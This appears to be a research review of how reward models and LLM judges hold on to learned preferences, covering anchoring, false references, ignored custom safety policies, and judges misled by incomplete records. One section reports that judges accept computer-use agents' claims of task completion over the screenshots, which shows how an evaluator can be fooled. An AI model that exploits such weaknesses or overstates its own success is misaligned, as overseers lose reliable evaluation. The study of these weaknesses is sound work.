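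More data reduced the final gap, while the choice of dataset made little difference. The researchers estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. This estimate is rough because only one of their dataset sizes was above 100,000, and it is specific to two base models and two kinds of value. In an exploratory extension, they trained reward models from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. On Skywork, its gap with the other models had not narrowed after 106,000 comparisons and may have widened.

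The paper lists further limits. One-word answers restrict which questions can be asked, and models differ in how they split words into tokens. Earlier automated searches for high-scoring longer answers gave qualitatively similar results, but that evidence is preliminary. The training runs used only models of 2 and 3 billion parameters. The effect on language models is also an inference from the top-scoring words, because no language model was trained against these reward models.

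A reward model resists revision if it moves less than the evidence requires, and a lasting gap alone does not show that. Two people who disagree about whether freedom matters more than love should still disagree after reading 50,000 corrections to computer programs. To call the reward models resistant, we would need to know how many labels bore on the disagreement and which side they favoured. Christian and colleagues did not measure this.

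### How hard the penalty pulls on a wrong ranking

The training penalty is an unlikely cause of the gap, because it corrects confident mistakes most strongly. A short derivation shows how strongly. Let m be the margin, the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry penalty is −log sigmoid(m), and the slope of the sigmoid is sigmoid(m) × (1 − sigmoid(m)). By the chain rule, the slope of the penalty is

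−sigmoid(m) × (1 − sigmoid(m)) / sigmoid(m) = −(1 − sigmoid(m))

The pull towards a larger margin therefore has size 1 − sigmoid(m), which can never exceed 1.

| Margin m | Model's current ranking | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | Wrong, confidently | 0.98 |
| −1 | Wrong | 0.73 |
| 0 | Undecided | 0.50 |
| +1 | Right | 0.27 |
| +4 | Right, confidently | 0.02 |

Under the Bradley-Terry penalty, a reward model cannot become stuck just because it is confidently wrong. A pair that it ranks wrongly by four points pulls with 98 percent of full strength, about twice as hard as a pair on which it is undecided. If developers used the squared error, (1 − sigmoid(m))², the pull would be only 0.03 at a margin of −4, against 0.25 at a margin of zero, so a confidently wrong model could become stuck.

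The pull on the margin still has to pass through the network's weights, and here some of it can disappear. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out what happens at the final scoring layer. The rest of the network turns each answer into a list of numbers, h, and the scoring layer combines them into one score. The size of the update to that layer is

(1 − sigmoid(m)) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

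The second factor is the distance between the two lists. If the model ranks two pairs wrongly by four points each, and the distance is 10 for one and 1 for the other, the updates have sizes 9.8 and 0.98. A third pair, which the model already ranks correctly by one point, gives an update of 2.7 if its distance is 10. That changes the scoring layer almost three times as much as the four-point mistake at distance 1, where the two answers are similar.

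Xie and colleagues found the same dependence when they measured updates to whole reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same error, those whose two answers had representations farther apart produced larger updates. Distances were smallest for reasoning questions, where the rejected answer may differ from the chosen one by a single faulty step. Dividing each pair's update by its distance, relative to a running average, raised accuracy on these questions from 75.4 to 80.7 percent for a Gemma model trained on Unified Feedback, and from 67.1 to 74.6 percent for a Llama 3.2 3B model trained on Skywork. Average accuracy over all categories rose by only 1.2 to 1.7 points.

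So the penalty can be slow to correct some mistakes for reasons unrelated to how strongly the model favours the wrong answers. This slow correction could contribute to the gap between Llama and Gemma if the networks represent the relevant answers similarly. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy, not leanings towards agency or communion, so their results do not show whether it does.

### Other explanations for the gap

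Christian and colleagues varied the source and amount of the labels. Their controlled runs leave several other explanations untested.

| Possible explanation | Status in their study | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Few labels bear on agency or communion | Not tested | Add pairs that differ mainly in this respect |
| The learning rate was too small | Held constant | Repeat the runs at several rates |
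| Low-rank updates restricted the change | Held constant | Repeat the runs with all weights trainable |
| A regulariser preserved the base model | Seen in released models, not isolated | Train with and without it on the same labels |
| The labels conflict | Not tested | Compare consistent labels with mixed ones |

Irrelevant labels seem the most plausible cause. An update to the scoring layer follows the difference between h(chosen) and h(rejected), so comparing two answers that express agency equally doesn't change the layer's weight on agency. Even a label that does bear on agency may teach the model little about it. Suppose the chosen answer gains three points for being more accurate but loses one because the model favours agency. The margin is then +2, and the pull is already down to 0.12. Training can increase the margin by rewarding accuracy more, without weakening the preference for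 agency.

This would explain why the gap stopped narrowing while other scores continued to change. A side experiment by Christian and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation. To validate their weighted score, they trained Gemma 2 2B to answer "greatest thing" questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", going through 360 examples 50 times. Afterwards, the model answered all nine held-out questions with words from that list. So a small set of directly relevant examples can overturn this kind of preference. But the experiment trained a language model to produce particular words, and did so much more intensively than the reward models were trained on comparisons.

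The side experiment on authority also shows that low rank does not by itself prevent training from changing a model's answers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each selected weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and columns, a rank-32 correction has 128,000 trainable numbers instead of 4 million. The reward models in the main experiment used rank 32. The side experiment used only rank 8 and still changed the model's answers.

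The authority experiment, however, used a learning rate of 0.0002, twenty times the rate in the reward-model runs. It is hard to tell from other work whether the lower rate was too low. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that the best rate can change with the rank or initialisation. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), different versions of LoRA performed about equally well on mathematical reasoning once each had its own tuned rate.

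*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with training all the weights, using classifiers that detect unsafe prompts. At learning rates fixed in advance, full training scored 84.6 percent and LoRA 82.6 percent. But LoRA did best on validation data at a quarter of its fixed rate, where it gained 3.4 points. Full training gained only 0.2 points from the same kind of tuning. Much of LoRA's apparent disadvantage may therefore have come from a learning rate that was too high. None of these three studies tested reward models, but they give good reason to repeat the reward-model runs at several learning rates before blaming LoRA or the labels.

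A more direct way to preserve old preferences is a regulariser, an extra term in the training penalty that discourages some kinds of change. Christian and colleagues examined a Llama and a Gemma reward model that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and released. That group had kept the base model's output layer for writing text and added a regulariser to preserve the model's ability to write. The gap between agency and communion remained striking, even though these models were trained on six times as much data as had roughly closed it in the controlled runs. The regulariser is a plausible cause, because it discourages changes to the network's starting representations. But the released models also differed from the controlled runs in their data and training procedure, and Christian and colleagues say that isolating the cause would need more targeted experiments.

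Conflicting labels are a weaker explanation for the gap. If a fraction f of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, the average pull towards A is f − sigmoid(m), where m here is A's lead over B. The pull reaches zero when the model gives A a probability f of winning. With 60 percent of labels for A, this happens at a lead of 0.41 points, whatever lead the model started with. If the labels split evenly, both the Llama and the Gemma model should become indifferent. Conflicting labels weaken the pull and can slow the change, but they draw both models towards the same lead, whereas irrelevant labels can leave each model where it began.

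### SEAL and the quality of the labels

Conflicting or mistaken labels matter more when researchers measure resistance by comparing a reward model with its labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) takes this approach, defining alignment resistance as the share of preference pairs on which a trained reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human rejected.

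Revel and colleagues studied two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Both were trained on datasets about summaries, web answers and instructions. The later model was also trained on 160,800 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness published by Anthropic. The researchers scored those comparisons with both models and asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each answer was helpful and harmless. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human, among the pairs where it preferred one answer.

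| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the human | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The later model disagreed with the human on 26 percent of all pairs, a rate called its alignment resistance. This rate overstates how often the model kept an old preference, because on 8 percent of all pairs the earlier model had agreed with the human and the later model did not. The later model could have kept an old preference despite the human labels only on the other 18 percent.

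Many of those labels may have been wrong. Where the disagreement persisted, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model about twice as often as with the human. This is not conclusive, since GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may have learned the same mistaken idea of helpfulness from similar text. But the 2024 version of *SEAL* also reports that GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73 percent of pairs, and that the researchers often could not tell the answers apart. If labellers pick the better of two close answers only 74 percent of the time, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will still disagree with 26 percent of the labels, without being resistant by the standard of good updating.

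The same comparison gives some evidence that relevant labels do change reward models. With other features held equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the earlier model and 2.09 points higher in the later one. The bonus for eloquence, which the labels did not target, fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Revel and colleagues compared two released models rather than following one through training, so their results don't show how quickly the preference for harmful text reversed.

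### Updating an old judge or training a new one

A better way to test whether an evaluator's old training has a lasting effect is to update the evaluator and compare it with one that never had that training. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with automated judges in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. Their judges were language models of 8 to 24 billion parameters that wrote out their reasoning and then chose the better of two answers, so they are similar to generative reward models but not to scalar ones.

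The main experiment used difficult mathematics problems with known solutions. Each comparison paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same language model. Singh and colleagues trained some judges on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and others on answers from newer, stronger models, which solved 42 to 50 percent. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the correct answer regardless of which answer came first.

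Every judge trained on weaker models' answers was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop alone doesn't prove that the judges had become outdated, because a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot. Comparing old and new judges on the same answers avoids that problem, and on the stronger models' answers the new judges were more accurate than the old ones in all nine combinations of base model and training method, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

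The researchers then trained some of the old judges further on the newer answers using direct preference optimisation, which makes a judge more likely to write a correct assessment than an incorrect one. The table shows by how many points each judge trailed a new judge on the stronger models' answers.

| Base model | Old judge | Old judge after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0 | 3.3 |
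| Ministral-8B | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-24B | 4.4 | 0.7 |

Further training removed the whole deficit for Ministral, most of it for Mistral and about half for Llama, so the old training does not necessarily leave a lasting handicap. Llama's remaining 3.3-point deficit could be an effect of the old training, but the second stage may also have needed a different learning rate or more updates. The updated judges kept most of their ability to judge the weaker models' answers, scoring between 1.7 points below and 0.7 points above the judges they had started from.

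These results show less persistence than the Qwen reward models did, perhaps partly because of the labels. Every pair in the judge experiment had a correct answer, and every label concerned the ability that the researchers later tested. General preference data rarely corrects a leaning towards love or freedom so directly. Even with these labels, the judges were less accurate on problems they had not trained on than on new answers to familiar problems in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. A judge that a developer has corrected on one set of questions may therefore still make the same mistake on others.

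### Does early correction work better?

The Llama and Gemma reward models changed most in the first part of training, so the same labels might have less effect later. The experiments above did not vary the order of the labels. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) varied the timing of a correction in a model that answers questions about videos. That model was rewarded for its own answers and did not score anyone else's, so the experiment is only an analogy for reward models.

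Xu measured how often the model gave the same answer after the video's frames were shuffled. The questions concerned the order of events, so an unchanged answer suggests that the model was relying on a shortcut instead of following the video. With a reward for correct answers alone, the share of unchanged answers rose from about 0.75 to 0.91, mostly between training steps 16 and 24. Xu then penalized correct answers that stayed the same after shuffling, applying the penalty for 50 steps from different starting points. When the penalty began before the rise, the share fell to 0.60. When it began during the rise, the share fell to between 0.74 and 0.78, and when it began afterwards, the share stayed between 0.78 and 0.88.

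The late penalty may just have needed more time. In another run, with the same penalty present from the start, the shortcut formed and then weakened from a peak of 0.89 to 0.67 over 150 steps. Xu calls this pattern "hysteresis-like" but does not claim true hysteresis, which would require raising the penalty and then lowering it. The experiments also used only one model.

Another reason for caution in applying the result to reward models is that the video model learned from rewards for answers it wrote itself. Once it relied on the shortcut almost every time, it may have produced few better answers for the penalty to favour. A reward model trained on human comparisons gets its examples from outside. If it ranks one wrongly by four points, the pull is 0.98 whether this happens at the first update or the last. The learning rate may have fallen by the last update, but developers can change that.

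## Judges that trust what they learned over the evidence supplied

Developers can correct a reward model's weights by retraining it, but they can correct a frozen judge only through its input, by adding a reference answer, a policy, a source or a record. In several experiments from 2026, judges often graded by what they had learned in training even when the input contradicted it. In other experiments, judges made the opposite mistake and followed one line of supplied text over better evidence next to it. The judges were language models that write out a verdict, and some could also read images, so the findings apply mainly to generative reward models.

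### False reference answers

*Judging Against the Reference* gave 13 judges false reference answers to about 3,450 factual questions. A random swap replaced the reference with another answer of the same type from the same set of questions. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, it changed the reference from the tiger Shere Khan to the actor Bing Russell. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

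The judges graded two answers against each reference. Their instructions were to grade by the reference, so the right verdicts were these:

| Reference shown | Answer to grade | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

A judge that only compared the answer with the reference would be equally accurate with true and false references. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 percent when true references were randomly swapped for false ones. With the false references, it rejected nearly every answer. It accepted only 14 percent of the answers that matched the false reference, and it correctly rejected most of the true answers, which did not match.

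Qwen-2.5-72B made a different mistake on the same questions when the reference answers were swapped for plausible false ones. It accepted 97 percent of the answers that matched the false reference, but also 59 percent of the true answers that contradicted it. Some of that 59 percent reflects ordinary leniency, since the model had accepted 31 percent of mismatched answers when the references were true.

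Most judges did badly on the science questions after random swaps. Llama-3.3-70B lost 60 points of accuracy, and ten others lost between 40 and 58. Larger models were not reliably better. The two exceptions were GPT-5, which lost 2.3 points, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason before answering, which lost 14. The version of the Qwen model without this training lost 49. *Task Matters* (2025) had earlier found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own knowledge when grading against a reference that contradicted it. Based on GPT-5.2's results on other tasks, the paper suggested that the problem might be worse in stronger models, but GPT-5's small loss as a judge is evidence against this.

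The losses were smaller for facts that change quickly, which a judge is less likely to have learned firmly. They were also smaller when the false reference named an obscure person instead of a famous one, perhaps because a judge knows enough about famous people to rule them out as the answer. Both patterns fit the earlier finding that judges graded normally once the replacement matched their own answer.

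The researchers tried several prompts on GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost on the science questions and on PopQA, which consists mostly of "who" questions.

| Prompt | Science, random swap | Science, plausible swap | PopQA, random swap | PopQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
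| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Telling the judge to use only the reference was the only change that helped on all four question sets with both kinds of swap, but most of the loss remained. Having the judge reason before its verdict improved its judgements on plausible swaps but worsened them on random swaps in three of the four sets. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge argued from its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer, and marked an answer wrong that matched the reference exactly.

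### Applying a reference or finding the truth

Whether the judge was wrong to fail "Bing Russell" depends on its task. If the task is to apply the reference, the judge should pass the answer because it matches, regardless of what the judge learned about *The Jungle Book* in training.

If the task is to find the truth, the reference is only evidence. Suppose a judge starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 that Shere Khan is right, and one reference in fifty is wrong. A reference that contradicts Shere Khan should divide the odds by about fifty, which leaves them at 200 to 1. A judge that updates well should therefore still fail "Bing Russell". The same kind of contradiction was enough to reverse the verdict of the earlier judge, which started at 19 to 1.

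A judge that grades by what it believes is true would therefore reject absurd references more often than plausible ones, and most of the judges did. This explains part of the result, but the judges were still wrong, because they had been told to grade by the reference. The researchers argue that a judge should follow such instructions whatever it has learned, since facts change after training and some tests use deliberately false answers. GPT-4o also had losses when explicitly told to use only the reference, so it is unlikely to have simply misunderstood the task.

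A judge that always follows the reference will also reward wrong answers when they match wrong references in the training set. A template could avoid this problem by letting the judge grade against the reference and separately report when the reference looks wrong. The experiments did not test such a template.

### Safety policies that judges did not follow

A policy makes a cleaner test than a reference because it sets definitions, which cannot be factually false. A newsroom may permit descriptions of violence that a children's service forbids, and a judge should apply whichever policy it receives. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges do this, including three models trained specially for safety evaluation.

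The main test used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, which human annotators had labelled by topic and severity. The judges classified the requests as safe or unsafe, first under an ordinary policy and then under altered ones. One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, including a neutral question about where to find self-harm resources.

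The judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts under the altered policies, but on average they changed 5 percent, including any changes in the wrong direction. Removing the ordinary policy from the prompt barely changed their accuracy. An evaluation that uses only an ordinary policy therefore can't show whether the judge is applying that policy or the one it learned.

Alloula and colleagues then kept the same requests and rules but asked the judges to sort the requests into class 1 and class 2, with no mention of safety. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts as before when the policies were altered, though still fewer than they should have, so they could evidently follow much of what the new rules required. Most judges also did well with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged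 15 to 45 percent of the requests that were dangerous by ordinary standards but safe under the sports policy.

Alloula and colleagues note that developers may have deliberately made the specialised safety judges harder to redirect. A chatbot should not drop its safety standards because a user's prompt redefines "unsafe", but a judge trained the same way may be unable to apply a customer's legitimate policy.

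The same judges could use new information in their input when it did not conflict with their training. Alloula and colleagues gave them 194 English requests that annotators had written to depend on slang or events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed unsafe requests and false alarms, by 0.06. Explaining regional terms in the multilingual requests gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges could already interpret most of them, in which case keeping their verdicts was not resistance. Across both sets, judges changed their verdicts more often on requests with rarer words. How readily a judge used explanations did not predict how readily it followed a new policy, so developers who need both abilities have to test them separately.

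### Arguments scored by agreement

What judges learned can also affect a score that is supposed to measure something else. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked 15 language models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, and changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6. Human raters gave both sentences 1, because neither offers any argument.

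Zahraei and colleagues found that every model they tested rated the negations of harmful or false claims higher than the originals. The average gap for harmful claims ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B under one prompt, and the largest gap in the study was 3.4. A bare assertion that agreed with a model's training could outscore a well-made argument for the opposite view. None of the four prompts removed the bias against harmful claims or misinformation, even though one instructed the models to judge rhetoric regardless of agreement.

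Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote when they scored bare assertions 5 or more. In 88 percent of these cases, the model wrote that the argument lacked support but still gave it a high score, typically because the claim was true. In another 11 percent it cited a vague scientific consensus that the argument never mentioned, and in 1 percent it invented specific studies.

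An informed reader may find true claims more persuasive, so Zahraei and colleagues tested whether training content itself changes the scores by inventing a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents that praised him and another on 836 that criticised him. In the copy trained on praise, the score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. In the copy trained on criticism, the score for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are extreme examples. Zahraei and colleagues report average shifts of between 1.0 and 1.7 points for groups of arguments.

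The shifts went in opposite directions, so general damage from fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation. They are good evidence that training content can cause the bias. But the experiment does not rule out the defence, because a model that finds true claims more persuasive would treat the documents about Anvik as its only information on him and shift in the same way. The training was also unusually repetitive, with 40 passes over the praise and 500 over the criticism.

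Zahraei and colleagues also followed one model, Tulu 3, through three stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the gap for misinformation was 2.44 points. Training on preference pairs, by direct preference optimisation, raised it to 3.29. It was 3.14 after a last stage that rewarded answers a program could check. The researchers attribute the increase to the preference stage. They attribute the bias itself to the training data because it persisted through all three stages, but this is weak evidence, since each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Separating the effects of the data and the method would require training with different methods on the same data. Scalar reward models also learn from preference pairs and might acquire a similar bias, but the study tested models that write their ratings.

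In another task, seven models checked claims against an authoritative document that supported the claims. When the claim was misinformation, Gemma-2-9B overrode the document 90 percent of the time, GPT-4o-mini 39 percent and OLMo-3-7B 19 percent. As with the false references, a judge asked to find the truth might be right to do this.

### New facts, with and without a source

A judge's errors matter more when it decides what another model will learn. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, fed a small language model a stream of true and false claims and let it learn only those a judge approved. Some claims concerned invented people, about whom no judge could know anything. Others were updates, real facts altered for the experiment and treated as newly true. Some claims came with a source, and the judge's prompt said that any source it received was correct.

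| Claim | phi4 (14 billion parameters) accepted | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) accepted |
|---|---|---|
| True, about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True, about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Update, with a source | 30% | 40% |
| Update, no source | 4% | 1% |
| False, about a known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The judges accepted no unsourced truths about invented people. This was not resistance to evidence, because they had no evidence to go on, but it did mean losing useful information. The stream contained 400 true facts about invented people and about 86 false ones, so most of these claims were worth learning, though the judges had no way of knowing that. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly, rejecting about half of the true claims, almost exactly the unsourced ones, and approving about 1 percent of the lies.

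The sourced updates are better evidence of resistance. phi4 accepted 99 percent of sourced claims about invented people, so it could use a source, but it accepted only 30 percent of sourced claims that contradicted what it had learned. Llama accepted 40 percent of these contradicting claims, but that result is harder to interpret because it also rejected a third of the sourced claims about invented people.

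With phi4 as the only check, the learning model learned 19 percent of the updates. Metales and Grabenheinrich raised this to 47 percent by checking whether each claim contradicted the model's original knowledge and letting those that did bypass the judge if a trusted source supported them. No lies got through this bypass as long as the sources were genuine. In a test with a simulated judge that was right 90 percent of the time, they then forged sources for 30 percent of the lies about known facts. The system learned 65 lies per 1,000 claims, compared with 41 when it relied on the judge alone. A judge that gives little weight to its sources will miss real changes in the world, but it also offers some protection against forgeries.

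### When an incomplete record outweighs the documents

Judges can also trust supplied text too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether four judges could tell that an answer cited an outdated document. The documents were RFCs, the numbered papers in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards. The publisher's index records which RFC has replaced which, so the right verdicts were known in advance.

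Each judge saw a question, such as which document specified a protocol on a given date, along with an answer citing one RFC and the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer RFC. In 48 cases, the newer RFC had replaced the cited one. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the replacement as its reason for objecting. In another 48 cases, used as decoys, the newer RFC had updated the older one without replacing it, so citing the older one was still correct.

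In most conditions the judge also received a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught every outdated citation except one that Gemma missed. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught, followed by its false alarms on the 48 decoys, for which the record was always right.

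| What the judge saw besides the documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 9 | 13 / 6 |
| Record: "in force" | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 9 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 11 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| Same record as an unverified note | 18 / 4 | 24 / 10 | 17 / 9 | 2 / 1 |
| Same record with a warning that it is incomplete | 22 / 6 | 23 / 8 | 17 / 7 | 5 / 1 |

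All four judges caught fewer outdated citations when given the incomplete record, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. The judges missed most of the outdated citations even with the wording "No replacement recorded", which is true of an incomplete record. Gemini probably also knew some of the replacements from training. In a pilot on partly different items, it identified 11 of 24 from the citation alone, and it did not flag the same citations at dates when they were still valid.

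Calling the record unverified, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude, but few for Gemma. Claude had lost only eight catches, so its recovery was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But false alarms also rose again, to roughly their level when the judges had no record.

The return of the false alarms suggests that the judges switched from the record to the documents instead of weighing the two together. Suppose a record is known to omit half of all replacements. A replaced document is then half as likely as a current one to be listed as "in force", so that listing should halve the odds of replacement. If the documents alone give odds of 20 to 1, the listing lowers them to 10 to 1 and the judge should still object. If they give odds of 1.5 to 1, the listing lowers them to 0.75 to 1 and the judge should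 pass the answer. Weighing both would therefore keep the clear catches and remove some doubtful false alarms. GPT-5.5 instead had the same totals with the warning as with no record, 23 catches and 8 false alarms.

This is not proof. If the judges had been confident in all their false alarms, halving the odds would not have changed any verdict. Some false alarms were also defensible, because the newer RFC introduced a new version of the protocol and a reader might prefer to cite it. GPT-5.5 and Claude also each caught nine outdated citations that the record listed as in force, so they did not always follow the record.

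The experiment also does not show why the judges relied on the record. Shah and colleagues suggest that trusting an official-looking record may have been reasonable when nothing cast doubt on it. Alternatively, the record, a short explicit line, may have been more noticeable than evidence the judges had to infer from two abstracts, or the judges may have treated it as part of the question. The recovery after a warning favours the first explanation, since the line was still just as short and explicit. The researchers contrast this recovery with an experiment on judges that had seen earlier scores, where a warning did not reduce the scores' overall influence.

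The judges accepted most of the missed citations without comment. Shah and colleagues therefore added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons a judge could give. Gemini used this reason for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. Gemini, at least, could report many of the conflicts it had passed over in silence once the format allowed it.

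### Agents that claim to have finished

Judges that evaluate computer-using agents face a conflict between text and images. The agent clicks and types to carry out a task, then often declares it complete. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (*OSReward*, 2026) collected 1,019 such runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, and had people decide whether each had succeeded. They then tested 27 vision-language models as judges. Each judge read the agent's reasoning and actions at every step and saw the last five screenshots.

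The judges were too lenient. Together, they wrongly accepted about three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected, although only 57 percent of the runs were failures. The best judge was right on 69.7 percent of 284 especially hard runs, which is no better than rejecting every run. Qwen3-VL-30B detected only 1.5 percent of the hard failures.

Sun and colleagues attribute the leniency to judges relying more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, 22.7 percent of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw changed only 5 to 7 percent of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same judge with some randomness.

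These tests always left at least one screenshot in place, so they don't show that the judges ignored the screen. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so on balance the text was helping. Most of that help came from the record of actions, since removing the agent's reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. It is plausible that a confident claim of success misleads the judge, but confirming this would require a test that changes only the claim.

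A judge may accept a failed run because the last screenshots do not show the failure, because it misreads them, or because it reads them correctly and accepts the agent's claim anyway. Only the last could be resistance to revising its judgement. Misreading probably accounts for some of the errors, as the judges had most trouble with failures that depended on reading the screen. A developer could check for misreading by having the judge describe the final screen before it gives a verdict. If it describes an unsaved file and then accepts the agent's claim to have saved it, misreading is not the cause.

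Sun and colleagues also trained reward models on nearly 100,000 judgements on which several strong judges had agreed. Before training, the smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, caught 14 percent of the hard failures and accepted 98 percent of the hard successes. After training, it caught 58 percent of the failures but accepted only 66 percent of the successes. The average of the two rates rose from 56 to 62 percent, so on these runs the model mostly became stricter and only slightly better at telling success from failure. Training can evidently change how readily a judge accepts a claim of success, but a judge that becomes stricter without being able to read the screen will reject good runs along with bad ones.

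## First impressions, earlier scores and commitment to a verdict

An automated judge's input often includes an earlier verdict on the work it is grading. A developer may have the judge score a draft, send the draft back for revision, and leave the old score in the prompt. A cheaper model may screen the work first and pass on its label. Or the judge may have given its own verdict earlier in the same conversation.

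How much weight a judge should give an earlier verdict depends on its source. A verdict from another person or system is evidence, and its strength depends on how often that source is right. The judge's own earlier answer is not new evidence, because the judge reached it from material it still has. Reasoning that only elaborates on a first impression adds no evidence either. Researchers have tested all three cases on language models that write out their scores or answers, so the findings apply mainly to automated judges and generative reward models.

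### Old scores in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight language models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 counted as acceptable. The texts were of moderate to good quality and covered summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The judges received no history in one condition and a label describing the text as a revision in another. In the third, they also received an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The score therefore contained no information about the text, but the researchers did not tell the judges this.

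The experiment involved 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the earlier-score condition with the no-history condition.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share accepted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
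| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Only Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change in score, and the changes in acceptance for the two larger Llama models were within the margin of error. The average drop was 0.05 points for code review and 0.28 to 0.34 points for the other tasks. This may be because code leaves less room for interpretation, though the effect on code also varied most between models.

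A judge that believed the old score was a genuine evaluation had some reason to lower its own, but it should have lowered it more for an old score of 1.0 than for one of 3.9. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.36 when it saw an old score, and the value of that score made almost no difference. The probability that it would begin its score with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7 percent to nearly 100. But on one of the summaries, each extra point in the old score raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.27, as it would if the judge were using the old score as evidence. These were single texts, so it is unclear which response is typical.

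The old score may not cause the whole effect. On the creative-writing text, the revision label alone lowered the average to 4.80, and the condition with a score also added an attempt number. Separating these influences would require a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies a related problem, in which the score attached to a reference answer shifts the judge's own scores.

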